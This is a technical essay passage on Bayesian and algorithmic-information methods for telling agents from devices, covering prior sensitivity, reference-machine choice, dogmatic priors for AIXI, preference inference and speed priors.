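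Adding contexts dilutes the device class in the same way. Suppose the floor of the corridor has alternating black and white tiles, and the observer lets devices react to the colour. The triangle ignores the colour, but the device mixture now has to learn the triangle's behaviour separately for each colour, from five steps each. Under the quarter prior, this raises the probability of "agent" after ten steps from 0.32 to 0.78. An observer can therefore make a system look like an agent by adding irrelevant detail to a device's input, or like a device by adding irrelevant goals.

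### The goal that every action satisfies

Adding a balloon in the wrong place is harmless to the device class, but adding some other goals may not be. A utility function that returns the same score whatever happens makes every action optimal, and it is very short to write down. Such a goal might therefore be expected to explain any behaviour and win every comparison unless the experimenter excludes it by hand, as the four-balloon list does.

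But a goal can permit a behaviour without predicting it. When all four moves are equally good, an agent chooses among them at random, so the constant goal gives each move a probability of 1/4. Its probability for ten steps down the corridor is about one in a million, against 1/11 for the goal ahead. Adding the constant goal to the list as a fifth goal lowers the probability of "agent" slightly, from 0.87 to 0.84. In the maze, it would score 36.3 nats on the circling run, including the nats for picking one goal out of five. That is slightly better than the balloons but still 18 nats worse than the device score. No choice of weight could make up the difference, because even with the maximum weight of 1 the constant goal would predict no better than chance.

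Some goals give every cell the same score except one. If that cell scores lower, nearly all moves are still tied, so the goal predicts almost as poorly as the constant goal. If it scores higher, the goal is a balloon described differently.

The objection does succeed against random behaviour. For 100 random moves, the constant goal costs 100 × ln 4, or 138.6 nats, plus ln 5, or 1.6 nats, for picking it out of five. The total of 140.2 is below the device score of 141.64. The probability of "agent" for the random run would rise from 8 per cent to about 80. (On the 99 published moves, the constant goal would do better still, at 138.9 nats.)

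This reversal assumes the usual ε-greedy rule, under which each of four equally good actions has probability 1/4 whatever the error rate ε. The variant that Orseau and colleagues use reserves a share ε for wrong actions even when there are none, so each move gets only (1 − ε)/4 and the four probabilities add up to less than 1. If this variant is taken literally, averaging over ε divides the probability of the record by 101, which adds 4.6 nats, brings the total to 144.9 and leaves "device" ahead. The verdict on the random run therefore depends on how one defines the rule when no action is wrong. Calling a random mover an agent whose goal is satisfied by anything would also not help predict its next move. An observer could reasonably leave the constant goal out, since the device class already contains a device that moves at random.

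### Agreeing on the next step and disagreeing on the class

The two observers in the corridor disagree much less about what the triangle will do than about what it is. After ten steps, the observer with the uniform prior gives another step forward a probability of 90 per cent, and the observer with the quarter prior gives it 93 per cent. After 100 steps the probabilities are 99.0 and 99.2 per cent, even though one observer is by then almost certain that the triangle is an agent and the other thinks it is probably a device.

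In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem that makes agreement of this kind the normal case. Observers who start with different beliefs but agree on which events have probability zero end up giving similar probabilities to all future events (*Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, 2022). QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions* illustrates this with a sceptic and an optimist who watch flips of the same coin. The sceptic initially gives heads a probability of 0.11, and the optimist gives it 0.89. If the coin lands heads 65 per cent of the time, both predictions approach 0.65. The optimist's prior predicts the flips better overall, but its advantage levels off at about 76 to 1 because further flips provide little evidence about which prior was better once both observers are predicting well.

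The theorem guarantees agreement about future observations, but that agreement doesn't settle whose prior was better or whether the system is an agent or a device. "Agent" and "device" are labels for two ways of arriving at the same forecast.

In the corridor, the observers can keep disagreeing even about predictions. The theorem does not cover a walk that stays flawless for ever, because both observers gave it probability zero. After 100 flawless steps, they give probabilities of 50 and 57 per cent to another 100 without a mistake. As the flawless walk gets longer, their probabilities that it will double in length without a mistake approach 50 and 59 per cent.

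The comparison changes when some steps are mistakes. The table compares three walks of 100 steps. Forward is always the best move, and the devices have a single context.

| Record of 100 steps | P(agent), uniform device prior | P(agent), quarter device prior |
|---|---|---|
| No mistakes | 0.998 | 0.22 |
| Nine mistakes, three of each kind | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Nine mistakes, all the same | 0.02 | 0.0003 |

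When the mistakes are evenly spread, both observers conclude "agent". Kass and Raftery give a rule that helps explain this. In large samples, changing a prior multiplies the Bayes factor by roughly the ratio of the new prior density to the old one at the values that fit the data best. For the walk with evenly spread mistakes, the quarter prior favors the devices by a factor of 2.8 under this rule, close to the exact factor of 2.7. If the triangle kept making mistakes at the same rate, this factor would stay about the same, while the penalty for learning three device probabilities instead of one error rate would keep growing. On the flawless walk, the best-fitting device lies at the edge of the range, where the quarter prior's density is infinite, so the advantage this prior gives the devices grows without limit as the walk continues.

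When all nine mistakes are the same, both observers conclude "device". A device can have a habit of turning left one time in eleven, but an agent under the ε-greedy formula can't, because its mistakes are equally likely to be of any kind. The two classes therefore no longer contain the same predictor, so the data can separate them.

Varying the balloon's position helps more than observing more steps in one direction. Suppose the experimenter moves the target balloon to a new side of the triangle after every ten steps, and the triangle always turns and heads straight for it. Devices receive the balloon's side as input, so they can match this behaviour perfectly, but they have to learn the right move for each side separately. The agent mixture has to identify the goal and the error rate only once. Under the quarter prior, the probability of "agent" is 0.32 after one position, 0.83 after two,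 0.99 after three and 0.999 after four, so forty varied steps are enough to achieve a result that a thousand steps in one direction could not.

### What a sensitivity analysis can catch

In ordinary estimation, the prior's influence fades as data accumulate, and people often choose priors for convenience. Kass and Raftery warn that this is unsafe in model comparison, where the influence doesn't fade in the same way. *The Bayesian Way* (2025), an overview, also notes that priors can heavily influence model selection even with large samples.

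Changing the prior can reverse a conclusion even in very ordinary settings. In *The Bayes Factor Reversal Paradox*, Lovric (2025) tests whether the average of a measured quantity is exactly zero, using 50 observations whose average is two standard errors from zero. The alternative hypothesis needs a prior on how far from zero the true average might be. A prior standard deviation of 0.8, in units of the spread of individual measurements, gives odds of 1.2 to 1 against zero, while 1.5 gives odds of 1.5 to 1 in favour of it. The conclusion reverses at 0.99. Lovric proves that such a reversal point exists for every result that is significant at the conventional 5 per cent level. Both results here are very weak evidence, though, and stronger evidence is harder to reverse. With an average three standard errors from zero, the reversal point moves to 12.7, which few people would defend as a prior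 standard deviation.

Kass and Raftery therefore recommend computing the Bayes factor over a range of priors, for example after halving and doubling their parameters. In the corridor, this check would make the result look more robust than it is. Starting from the uniform prior, doubling a to 2 gives a probability of "agent" of 0.98 after ten steps, and halving it gives 0.59. The result is "agent" for all three values of a, but it flips at about 0.41, just outside the range. Plotting the probability against a would reveal the flip. *Efficient Bayes Factor Sensitivity Analysis via Posterior Density Ratios* (Bartoš, Marsman and colleagues, 2026) shows how to obtain such a curve for complicated models from a single extra fit instead of one fit per prior.

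Considering every possible prior is too broad a test. *A Fully Specified Bayes Factor Range for Hypothesis Testing and Sensitivity Analysis* (2026), which is about evidence from case studies, computes a worst case by giving the rival hypothesis the prior that best fits the observations. In the corridor example, this prior puts all the device weight on the device that always goes forward. The odds are then 44 to 1 for "device" after ten steps and 404 to 1 after 100. If the agent prior is chosen the same way, with all its weight on the goal ahead and an error rate of zero, the odds are exactly even at every length. Kass and Raftery caution that the class of all priors can be too large to give useful bounds. An observer has to justify a narrower range on grounds other than the calculation itself.

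Bartoš and colleagues also partly defend this dependence on the prior. They treat the prior as part of the model, so someone who changes it is asking a different question and should expect a different answer. On this view, the two observers in the corridor don't contradict each other, because one compares the goal with devices of every sort, most of which move erratically, and the other compares it with devices that tend to repeat themselves. This fairly describes what each has computed, but the question "Is this triangle an agent?" leaves open which devices to compare the goal with, and in the corridor the answer depends on that choice.

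## Changing the reference machine on finite data

The two observers in the corridor had to choose several priors separately. An observer who uses the universal prior chooses only the reference machine, and the weight of every device and every goal then follows from the length of its shortest program on that machine. Any effect of the prior on the odds therefore comes from the choice of machine. On a short record, changing the machine can shift the odds more than any change of prior did in the corridor.

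### How far the odds can move

Take one device d and one goal g. With universal-prior weights on machine U, the logarithm of the posterior odds for "agent", in bits, is

K_U(d) − K_U(g) + E.

E is the evidence, measured as how many more bits d needs than g to encode the record. Suppose for now that E doesn't depend on the machine. By the invariance theorem, moving from U to another machine V changes each description length by at most c bits. In the worst case, one length grows by c bits and the other shrinks by c, so their difference changes by 2c bits and the odds change by a factor of 2^(2c) = 4^c.

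The same bound holds for whole classes of models. A mixture is a sum of terms, and since each term changes by at most a factor of 2^c, so does the sum. The ratio of two mixtures therefore changes by at most a factor of 4^c, which is about a thousand for a translation constant of 5 bits, a million for 10 bits and a trillion for 20 bits. The comparison is certain to favor the same class on both machines only if its margin exceeds 2c bits.

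Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, derive the same factor for the prior weight of a single hypothesis. They rescale the weights on each machine to sum to 1. The change in description length contributes one factor of 2^c, and the rescaling contributes another.

Some predictors, such as neural networks, only approximate an ideal universal mixture. When the reference machine changes, the bound on an exact mixture's extra prediction error grows in proportion to c. For a predictor that falls short of the ideal by η bits, the bound also contains a term proportional to 4^c × η. With c at 10 bits and a shortfall of a thousandth of a bit, that term is about 1,000. This is a worst case, but nobody can compute the universal prior exactly, so any practical agent-or-device test that relies on it would also be approximate.

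The bound on the odds is tighter if the two translators differ in length. Suppose a translator of *a* bits runs U's programs on V, and one of *b* bits runs V's programs on U. Moving from U to V then lengthens a description by at most *a* bits and shortens it by at most *b*, so the log odds change by at most *a* + *b*.

### A machine that reverses the verdict

Suppose that on U a device takes 200 bits to describe and a goal takes 40, and that both predict the record perfectly. The agent model then leads by 160 bits. Let V be a machine that runs this device if a program starts with 0 and ignores the remaining bits. If the program starts with 1, V runs the rest of it on U.

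V is universal because it can run every program that U can, with one extra bit. The device now takes 1 bit and the goal takes 41, so "device" leads by 40 bits, or odds of about a trillion to 1. Switching from U to V has gained the device 200 bits on every rival, even though the record is the same. This shift is close to the limit of a + b. Running U's programs on V takes 1 extra bit, while running V's programs on U takes about 200, because the translator has to contain the device.

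The same construction works for a goal. For the triangle that runs in circles, a contrived goal can score 1 for each move the circling rule would make and 0 for any other. On an ordinary machine, describing this goal requires describing the rule, so it saves no bits. On a machine where the program 0 stands for this goal, the description takes one bit. If that advantage is too small, the machine can require every other program to start with twenty 1s, or two hundred. So for any verdict on a finite record, some universal machine gives the opposite one.

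An observer who picks the machine before seeing the data can't do this, because building V requires knowing which device to favour. Short names are also scarce, so a machine chosen in advance is unlikely to have a ten-bit name for an unfamiliar 200-bit device. A wrong guess does little harm, because the record soon rules out the favoured device. V and U then give the same odds, since every remaining description is one bit longer on V than on U.

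This is a good answer to someone who suspects cheating, but two honest observers may have picked different machines in advance. A roboticist's language might have a one-word command for following a wall, and an economist's might have one for maximising a quantity. Each observer may think the other's machine looks much like V. The rule can't settle which of them to believe, because both followed it.

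### Real translators and the margins in the maze

Binary lambda calculus, one of the smallest universal languages, offers a useful way to gauge how large translation constants are in practice. Its programs consist only of functions and their application to one another. In *Binary Lambda Calculus and Combinatory Logic*, Tromp (2006) encoded such programs in bits and wrote very compact interpreters for them, partly to get concrete limits on program size.

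An interpreter for binary lambda calculus, written in the language itself, takes 232 bits, according to the notes on Tromp's entry in the IOCCC, a contest for deliberately obscure C programs. Justine (2022) reports one of 170 bits for a closely related version. These figures indicate how much space the rules of even a minimal language take up, but they are not translation constants, because a language needs no translation into itself. Translating between dissimilar languages can take much more space. Tromp's contest entry, for example, implements binary lambda calculus in 650 bytes of C, or 5,200 bits of program text.

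The next table compares these sizes with the maze. The last column is half the margin, the largest translation constant that cannot reverse the verdict.

| Trajectory | Verdict | Margin (bits) | Largest safe c (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random moves | device | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | agent | 9.9 | 4.9 |
| Slow route to the blue balloon | agent | 16.6 | 8.3 |
| Following walls | device | 24.9 or 36.7 | 12.4 or 18.4 |
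| Running in circles | device | 28.1 | 14.0 |
| Changing goals, with the switching prior | agent | 49.3 | 24.7 |

All of the safe values are far below 170. Even a full list of the moves, at 2 bits per move, takes only 50 bits for the circling run and 132 for the slow route to the blue balloon, less than either interpreter. A character of ordinary program text usually takes 8 bits, so the magenta margin is little more than one character. A language that spells a command "fwd" instead of "forward" saves 32 bits each time a program uses it.

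An ordinary change of language might not reverse these verdicts. The odds change by a factor of 4^c only if one description gets c bits longer and the other gets c bits shorter. A language that requires a 100-bit header in every program lengthens both by 100 bits and doesn't change the odds. Still, the invariance theorem can't guarantee any verdict in the maze. Defending one requires checking how long the descriptions of these rules and goals are on particular machines.

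In *Algorithmic complexity for psychology*, Gauvrit, Singmann and colleagues (2014) warn that for sequences of roughly 5 to 50 symbols, different machines can give different complexities and even rank the same strings in a different order. They add that no machine is the objective default. The shorter maze runs are about as long as these sequences, so we might expect the same problem there.

Their own estimates come from running small Turing machines, nearly ten trillion of one type, and counting how often each string appears as output. They also report that these counts correlate with counts from quite different simple computers, such as cellular automata. This agreement makes it reasonable to call a strictly alternating run of heads and tails simpler than an irregular one, but it doesn't determine the difference in complexity between a rule and a goal to within ten bits.

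*LT2C2* (Romano, Sigman and Figueira, 2013) gives an example of how the ranking can change. The first 40 binary digits of π after the point look patternless to people, but a language with a built-in command for π describes them very briefly. Romano and colleagues built their language from operations that people use in their heads, such as printing and repeating, and deliberately made it too weak to find patterns of this kind. It isn't universal, so it couldn't serve as a reference machine, but a universal machine could have short names for printing and repeating and a very long one for π.

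Orseau and colleagues built the priors by hand, so the maze margins don't come from program lengths. The margins therefore measure how much the priors can be re-weighted before the verdict changes, whether the new weights come from another reference machine or another source.

Re-weighting the goals affects the two verdicts differently. Each of the four goals starts with a weight of 1/4, and no weight can exceed 1, so re-weighting can improve the agent mixture's score by at most a factor of 4, or 2 bits. Every "device" margin in the table is larger than that, even the one for random moves, so re-weighting these goals can't change those verdicts to "agent", though adding new goals might.

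The "agent" verdicts have no such protection, because an observer can make a weight as low as they like. If the language needed 12 bits instead of 2 to name the magenta balloon, the verdict on the magenta run would be "device", assuming the other three goals explain that run poorly.

### How much data outweighs a gap

The loss from giving the right hypothesis a low prior weight is a fixed number of bits, so it becomes negligible per step as the record grows, and predictions soon depend little on the machine. But the posterior odds depend on the total, and there the loss remains in full. It stops mattering only if the evidence E keeps growing:

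steps needed ≈ gap in bits ÷ average evidence per step in bits.

On V, the device model led the goal model by 40 bits. If the goal model then began to predict better by an average of half a bit per step, it would catch up after 80 more steps. With a 170-bit translator in each direction, two observers' comparisons could differ by as much as 340 bits, which would take 680 steps to make up at the same rate.

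Rates from the maze suggest that even a large gap closes quickly when two explanations regularly predict different things. The circling run yielded 28.1 bits in 25 steps, or 1.1 bits per step, and the slow route to the blue balloon yielded 16.6 bits in 66 steps, or 0.25 bits per step. At those rates, 340 bits would take about 300 and 1,350 steps, or 5 and 23 minutes for a robot that makes one move per second. These figures are rough because both rates include the early steps, when the mixtures were still learning.

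The gap is hard to close when the two models rarely make different predictions. For the woman with the umbrella, the rule of carrying it whenever rain is forecast and the goal of staying dry lead to different predictions only when a neighbour offers her a lift. Suppose that happens on one rainy morning in a hundred and yields 5 bits of evidence each time. The average is 0.05 bits per rainy morning, so closing a gap of 10 bits takes 200 rainy mornings and closing a gap of 340 bits takes 6,800. If nobody ever offers her a lift, there is no evidence to separate the models and the gap never closes.

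### The agent's own reference machine

So far the reference machine has affected only the weights of hypotheses. It can also affect what an agent hypothesis predicts if the agent is uncertain about its environment, as the general definition allows. Such an agent has its own prior over possible environments, which determines what the agent expects each action to lead to, and so which actions are best for its goal. If this prior is universal, it depends on a reference machine. Changing that machine changes E, which the calculation above held fixed, so the 4^c bound no longer applies.

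The extreme case is AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter defined in 2000. AIXI gives every computable environment a weight from a universal prior, updates the weights by Bayes' rule, and always takes the action with the highest expected reward. Orseau and colleagues mention "inverting" AIXI, which means inferring from behaviour which rewards such an agent is maximising. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed how strongly AIXI's actions depend on the reference machine.

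The paper's main construction is the *dogmatic prior*, which starts from any universal mixture ξ (xi), any computable policy π and a small number ε, unrelated to the error rate. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a policy's value is a weighted average of its future rewards.

1. Define an environment ν (nu) that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows π. After the first departure from π, it gives a reward of 0 for ever. Leike and Hutter call this "hell".
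2. Form a new mixture, ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ. Every computable environment still has a positive weight, so ξ′ is universal too.
3. While the agent follows π, ν and ξ make identical predictions. No observation can therefore count against ν, whose share of the total weight stays at 1/(1 + ε).
4. Under ξ′, following π is worth at least as much as it was under ξ. Departing from π is worth nothing if ν is true and at most 1 if ξ is, so its expected value is at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε.

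The action π prescribes is therefore the only optimal one as long as following π has an expected value above ε. If ε is 0.01, the agent is 99 per cent sure that any departure from π leads to hell, and it will depart only if it expects almost no value from following π.

Leike and Hutter draw two corollaries. For any computable policy, some universal prior makes AIXI perform almost exactly as well as that policy in every environment. If the agent cares only about a fixed number of steps, then for any policy, computable or not, some universal prior makes that policy's actions the only optimal ones at each of those steps.

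This could reverse the result for the circling triangle. Suppose the triangle wants a balloon but is nearly certain that leaving its circle would put every balloon permanently out of reach, and thinks there is a small chance that one will turn up if it keeps circling. Circling is then its best policy. If the observer attributes this belief to the agent whichever balloon it wants, the 25 moves have probability 1/26 under every goal, a score of 3.3 nats. The device score is 18.0 nats, so "agent" wins by 21 bits instead of losing by 28.

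Another of their constructions, the *indifference prior*, can reverse a verdict in the opposite direction. It applies to an agent that cares only about its next m steps. With two possible actions, the machine uses the first m bits of every program, one per step, to decide whether to swap the actions before the environment receives them. All combinations of these bits have equal weight, so the agent expects the same results whatever it does. Every action is therefore optimal for all m steps. A similar construction works for more than two actions.

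Suppose the triangle on the slow route to the blue balloon has such a prior and cares only about those 66 steps. All four moves are then always tied, so the usual ε-greedy rule gives each move a probability of 1/4 under every goal. The agent score worsens from 72.0 nats to 91.5 nats. The device score is 83.5 nats, so "device" is now favored by 11.5 bits, whereas "agent" was previously favored by 16.6 bits.

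The invariance theorem protects prediction from this, but Leike and Hutter conclude that there can be no such theorem for AIXI, because a predictor sees the correct answer whatever it guesses, while an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. AIXI learns to predict the rewards of its own policy accurately, but a dogmatic agent never tries anything else, so it never finds out that hell doesn't exist. In one of their examples, an agent earns a reward for each bit it predicts correctly. With a suitable dogmatic prior, it keeps to a policy that gets one bit in three right, although random guessing would get half.

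Some agents are less vulnerable. AIXI succeeds at such prediction tasks if it looks only one step ahead. An agent with a drive to explore can also overcome its prior, and Leike and Hutter cite a design whose average performance approaches the optimum on any reference machine. But such an agent has to take exploratory actions that it expects to be very dangerous or to lose it a lot of reward, so it isn't a natural model of most systems an observer might want to classify.

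A related measure of intelligence has the same weakness. In 2007 Hutter and Shane Legg, who helped originate the agent-or-device test, defined a policy's intelligence as its expected reward averaged over all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. Leike and Hutter prove that any computable policy, even one that does nothing, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum with a suitable choice of universal machine.

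A dogmatic machine can be close to an ordinary one, at least in one direction. Running an ordinary machine's programs on a dogmatic one adds at most log₂(1/ε) bits, rounded up, which is 7 bits for an ε of 0.01. In the other direction, Leike and Hutter's upper limit is the sum of the description lengths of the ordinary machine, the policy π and the number ε, plus a constant. The ordinary machine's description length is the length of a self-interpreter, such as the 170-bit and 232-bit ones for binary lambda calculus.

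The description length of π in that sum suggests a partial remedy, which is to penalize an agent explanation by the number of bits needed to describe the agent's beliefs. Anyone with a description of the dogmatic environment can recover the policy by checking which actions avoid hell, so the description can't be much shorter than the policy's own. With the penalty, an agent explanation that relies on such beliefs would be hardly any shorter than one that describes a device following the policy directly. Orseau and colleagues' agent mixture doesn't include this penalty, and an observer who added it would still have to choose a reference machine to count the bits.

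## Universal priors, mutual imitation and the price of computation

The examples so far compare a goal with one device or a limited class of devices. An observer who puts a universal prior on both sides considers every computable device and every computable goal. The two classes then overlap almost completely, because each can imitate the other using a fixed number of extra bits. The number of extra bits needed in each direction limits the odds however much data the observer collects, and both numbers depend on the reference machine.

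### How each class copies the other

Suppose that a device program of ℓ bits has weight 2^(−ℓ), programs for utility functions are weighted the same way, and the device and agent classes have equal prior probability. Suppose also that the observer knows the environment, as in the maze, and, for now, that agents make no mistakes.

Some program of *a* bits can take any utility function and work out the best action after any history. Call it the *planner*. Joined to an ℓ-bit goal, it forms a device of ℓ + *a* bits, since the whole is simply a rule from histories to outputs, and this device does exactly what the agent would do. So for every goal in the agent mixture, the device mixture contains a term that makes the same predictions with 2^(−a) times the weight. Different goal programs lead to different device programs, so nothing counts twice, and

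M_d ≥ 2^(−a) × M_g.

Orseau and colleagues make this half of the argument in a remark on the universal prior. They note that the prior contains an "interpreter" for all agents, so describing an agent as a device adds at most the length of the interpreter to the description.

Copying in the other direction uses a contrived goal like the circling triangle's, with a point for each output that matches the device's rule. Any deterministic device has one. A mismatch loses a point now and gains nothing later, so the rule's output is always the single best action. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), a research programme for a mathematical theory of agents, Vanessa Kosoy points out that a goal of this kind makes a policy optimal whatever the agent believes about its environment. If the instructions for turning a rule into such a goal take *b* bits, then

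M_g ≥ 2^(−b) × M_d,

and the two inequalities together give

2^(−b) ≤ M_g / M_d ≤ 2^a.

This two-sided limit follows from the 2018 definitions, but Orseau and colleagues do not state it as a theorem. It works like the invariance theorem, with two ways of describing a policy in place of two programming languages.

The limit changes an earlier example, which compared only two hypotheses and favored a 40-bit goal over a 200-bit device by 160 bits. The class of all computable devices also contains the planner joined to that same goal. If the planner takes 20 bits, this combined device takes 60, so the agent hypothesis leads the whole class by at most 20 bits.

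The limit still allows odds far from even. The shortest interpreters for binary lambda calculus take 170 bits or more, so a planner might easily take 200 in a language that small, which would allow odds of 2^200 to 1. But the margin eventually stops growing. It settles near *a* bits for "agent" if the shortest way to write the policy is as a planner and a goal, and at no more than *b* bits for "device" if the shortest way is to write the rule directly. The comparison may well favor the right hypothesis in both cases, but the size of the margin depends on the length of the planner or of the wrapper around the rule, and would be about the same for any two goals in the same environment.

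A language could easily make both lengths small. Suppose it has a three-bit command for "choose the best action for the following goal" and another for "reward the following rule". The odds for "agent" then stay between 1 to 8 and 8 to 1, so its probability stays between 11 and 89 per cent for every system and every record. This language favours no system in advance, unlike the verdict-reversing machine, which needed a short name for one particular device.

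### Where the limits give way

The upper limit holds only if a computer can run the planner. Such a planner exists for a finite maze, but AIXI is uncomputable. No device program can reproduce AIXI's policy, so an observer who inverts AIXI considers agents that no device matches exactly.

The lower limit assumes deterministic devices. Suppose a device can make four moves but only turns left, with probability 70 per cent, or right, with probability 30 per cent. An agent in the 2018 definition chooses evenly among tied best actions and evenly among wrong ones, so no goal reproduces that pattern. A wider class of agents that can give each action its own probability would restore the match. Without it, the agent class can still store the recorded choices in sequence inside a contrived goal. With an efficient code, the extra code length grows only with the logarithm of the record's length, but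 such a goal does not help predict the next choice.

Allowing for mistakes also affects the lower limit. Under the uniform prior on the error rate, copying a deterministic device takes *b* + log₂(T + 1) bits instead of *b*, even if the record is flawless. The extra term is about 10 bits after a thousand steps and 20 after a million, so the lower limit falls slowly as the record grows, as "agent" did in the corridor under the quarter prior. An observer can prevent this by putting half of the prior weight on an error rate of exactly zero, which replaces the growing term with at most one bit. The upper limit still holds, because a device program can include the averaging over error rates as well as the planner.

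### Inferring a goal when the planner is unknown

Contrived goals also cause trouble for an observer who is sure that a system has goals and is trying to identify them. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked whether a preference for short descriptions can reveal what an imperfectly rational person wants.

They assume the observer knows the environment and the person's complete, deterministic policy, so further observation would provide no new information. The observer then has to split the policy into a reward function and a planner. The reward function scores each action in each state between −1 and 1. The planner is any rule, rational or not, that turns reward functions into policies, and it contains all of the person's biases. A planner and a reward function are *compatible* with the policy if the planner,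 applied to that reward function, produces it.

Compatibility alone rules out no reward function at all, since for any of them there is a planner that ignores it and outputs the right policy anyway. One might hope that such pairs are needlessly complicated. But Armstrong and Mindermann list three degenerate pairs that are very simple to build from the policy:

- a planner that follows the policy whatever the reward, with a reward of zero everywhere;
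- a greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for everything else;
- an "anti-greedy" planner, which takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with that same reward function multiplied by −1.

The planner that ignores its reward is a device by another name, and the greedy planner's reward function is the contrived goal.

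To prove that these pairs are short, Armstrong and Mindermann need to assume that the language is *c-reasonable*, meaning that none of the following conversions ever adds more than c bits to the shortest description of a pair. Given any compatible pair, a program can apply the planner to the reward function, which yields the policy, and then repackage the policy as one of the degenerate pairs. A program can also reverse the signs of the planner and the reward function together.

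Converting the simplest compatible pair into any of the three degenerate pairs adds at most c bits, so all three lie within c bits of the minimum. If c is 10, the simplicity prior can favour the simplest pair over a degenerate one by a factor of at most about a thousand. Observations cannot increase this factor, because both pairs yield the same policy.

A companion result concerns reversed goals. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that treats a reward function R as p treats −R. Then −p applied to −R gives the same policy as p applied to R. In the umbrella example, the negated pair describes a woman who wants to get wet and reliably picks the worst means. Negating both the planner and the reward turns either pair into the other, so their description lengths differ by at most c bits, and we can't use simplicity to distinguish what a person wants from what they want to avoid.

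Armstrong and Mindermann give a more realistic example from poker. Alice has a full house, and Bob, who has been playing very confidently, can beat it only if he holds one particular pair of cards. She calls. She may want the money and think, given the probabilities, that he probably doesn't have the pair, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and think, given his confidence, that he probably does. Her call is consistent with both goals, even though they are exact opposites in this hand.

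All agents in the 2018 definition share one planner, which finds the best action and then sometimes errs at random. That excludes nearly all of Armstrong and Mindermann's pairs, but the uniform prior on the error rate leaves some of the ambiguity. Suppose there are two possible actions, no ties, and a discount factor of zero, so only the next score counts. If a system makes the best move for some goal eight times out of ten, it makes the best move for the opposite goal the other two times. The formula gives eight mistakes the same probability as two, so the goal and its opposite explain every record equally well.

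### What Armstrong and Mindermann prove and what they argue

The theorems show that a simplicity prior doesn't rule out the degenerate pairs. The problem would be worse if the pair that people would accept as correct were much longer than these, because the prior would then give the degenerate pairs more weight. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it is much longer, and state this as a conjecture. A proof would need a formal definition of a "reasonable" pair, which they observe would probably solve the whole problem by itself.

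One of their arguments is that human biases contain a lot of detail. In experiments on *anchoring*, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, apparently more strongly for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's planner has to include the sizes of such effects, but so does a complete description of the policy, because the effects show up in behaviour. For the conjecture to hold, the correct pair must contain information that the policy lacks.

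People disagree about what is rational. In one study, American and Indian participants explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. People also give different answers about the rational choice in the Allais paradox, a well-known pair of gambles, and some change their minds after hearing an argument. So any particular split of a policy into planner and reward function partly reflects the culture and history of whoever makes it. This is good evidence that the policy doesn't determine a unique split, but weaker evidence that every acceptable split has a long description, since the simplest of many acceptable ones might take only a few extra bits to specify.

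The theorems also depend on the language. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that a rigged language, like the verdict-reversing machine, could make the correct pair shorter than any other. They exclude such languages by requiring a value of c that seems intuitively low, and call the question of which languages are reasonable a long-standing open problem. Still, only an odd language would make the conversions they need long, because these are generic operations such as "apply this function" and "change the sign".

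### Charging for running time

Both copying arguments leave out running time, which is unrealistic for planning. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) notes that even an environment with a short description may require extensive computation to predict what actions will lead to. The rules of go fit on a page, yet no computer could search every possible game. A device that copies a perfect player by planning would have to do that search, so a penalty for running time might separate rules from goals again.

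An observer could impose a hard limit on computation. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) defines a version of description length that considers only programs within a fixed budget of steps and memory. As the budget grows, this length falls towards the ordinary one, up to an additive constant. If the budget is tight, the planner may exceed it, and the device class would then need a faster program, which would probably be much longer.

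The *speed prior*, which Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced in 2002, makes a gradual charge instead. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, study a variant in which a program of ℓ bits that runs for t steps has a weight of 2^(−ℓ)/t. Its cost in bits is

ℓ + log₂ t.

Doubling the running time therefore adds the same penalty as making the program one bit longer. The logarithm is a natural choice because trying every string of n bits takes about 2^n steps, so searching for n bits adds about the same penalty as writing them into the program.

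Filan and colleagues prove that the strings no program can produce within t steps have a total weight of at most 1/t under their prior. Even so, on a sequence that a deterministic program can compute in polynomial time, the prior's number of wrong predictions grows only with the logarithm of the sequence's length. Unlike the universal prior, theirs is computable. Their method takes doubly exponential time in general, and they prove that no method can compute the prior in polynomial time.

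Orseau and colleagues suggest the speed prior as a somewhat more computable choice for devices, and say that it greatly weakens the invariance theorem. A device that copies an agent now incurs a penalty of *a* + log₂ t bits, and t may be enormous. The choice of machine can also matter more. Filan and colleagues assume that one universal machine can imitate another with only a polynomial slowdown. If a program takes 2^60 steps on one machine and 2^120, the square of that, on another, its penalty rises by 60 bits plus the translator's length. This difference between machines can grow with running time, so it has no fixed upper limit.

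### Why everything starts to look like an agent

Orseau and colleagues' proposal penalizes only devices for computation time. Computing an agent's best actions with the value formula adds no penalty, so a goal is penalized only for its length. Together with contrived goals, this causes a problem that they point out: if a goal can represent any device, "everything may look like an agent".

A wall-following rule with a 30-bit program that runs for 2^20 steps, about a million, scores 30 + 20 = 50 bits as a device, where the 20 bits account for running time. If turning a rule into a contrived goal takes 10 bits, the corresponding agent scores 30 + 10 = 40 bits, not counting any bits for its unknown error rate. The agent scores 10 bits lower even though its description contains the same rule, because running time isn't counted when the rule is inside a goal.

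To compensate, Orseau and colleagues propose a heavier penalty on goals, for example a weight of 2^(−2ℓ) instead of 2^(−ℓ), so that each bit of a goal counts twice. The contrived goal now has a penalty of 80 bits, against 50 for the device, so the wall-follower is again classified as a device. A contrived goal can now score better than the device only if log₂ t exceeds ℓ + 2*b*, which for the wall-follower would take more than 2^50 steps.

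In a more demanding invented example, the verdict depends heavily on the factor of two applied to goal length. The goal takes 50 bits, the planner takes 20, and working out the behaviour takes 2^60 steps. The total for "device" is 50 + 20 + 60 = 130 bits. If goal length counts double, the total for "agent" is 100 bits, so "agent" is favoured by 30 bits, or odds of about a billion to 1. If goal length counts triple, the total for "agent" is 150 bits, so "device" is favoured by 20 bits, or about a million to 1. The verdict changes at a multiplier of 2.6.

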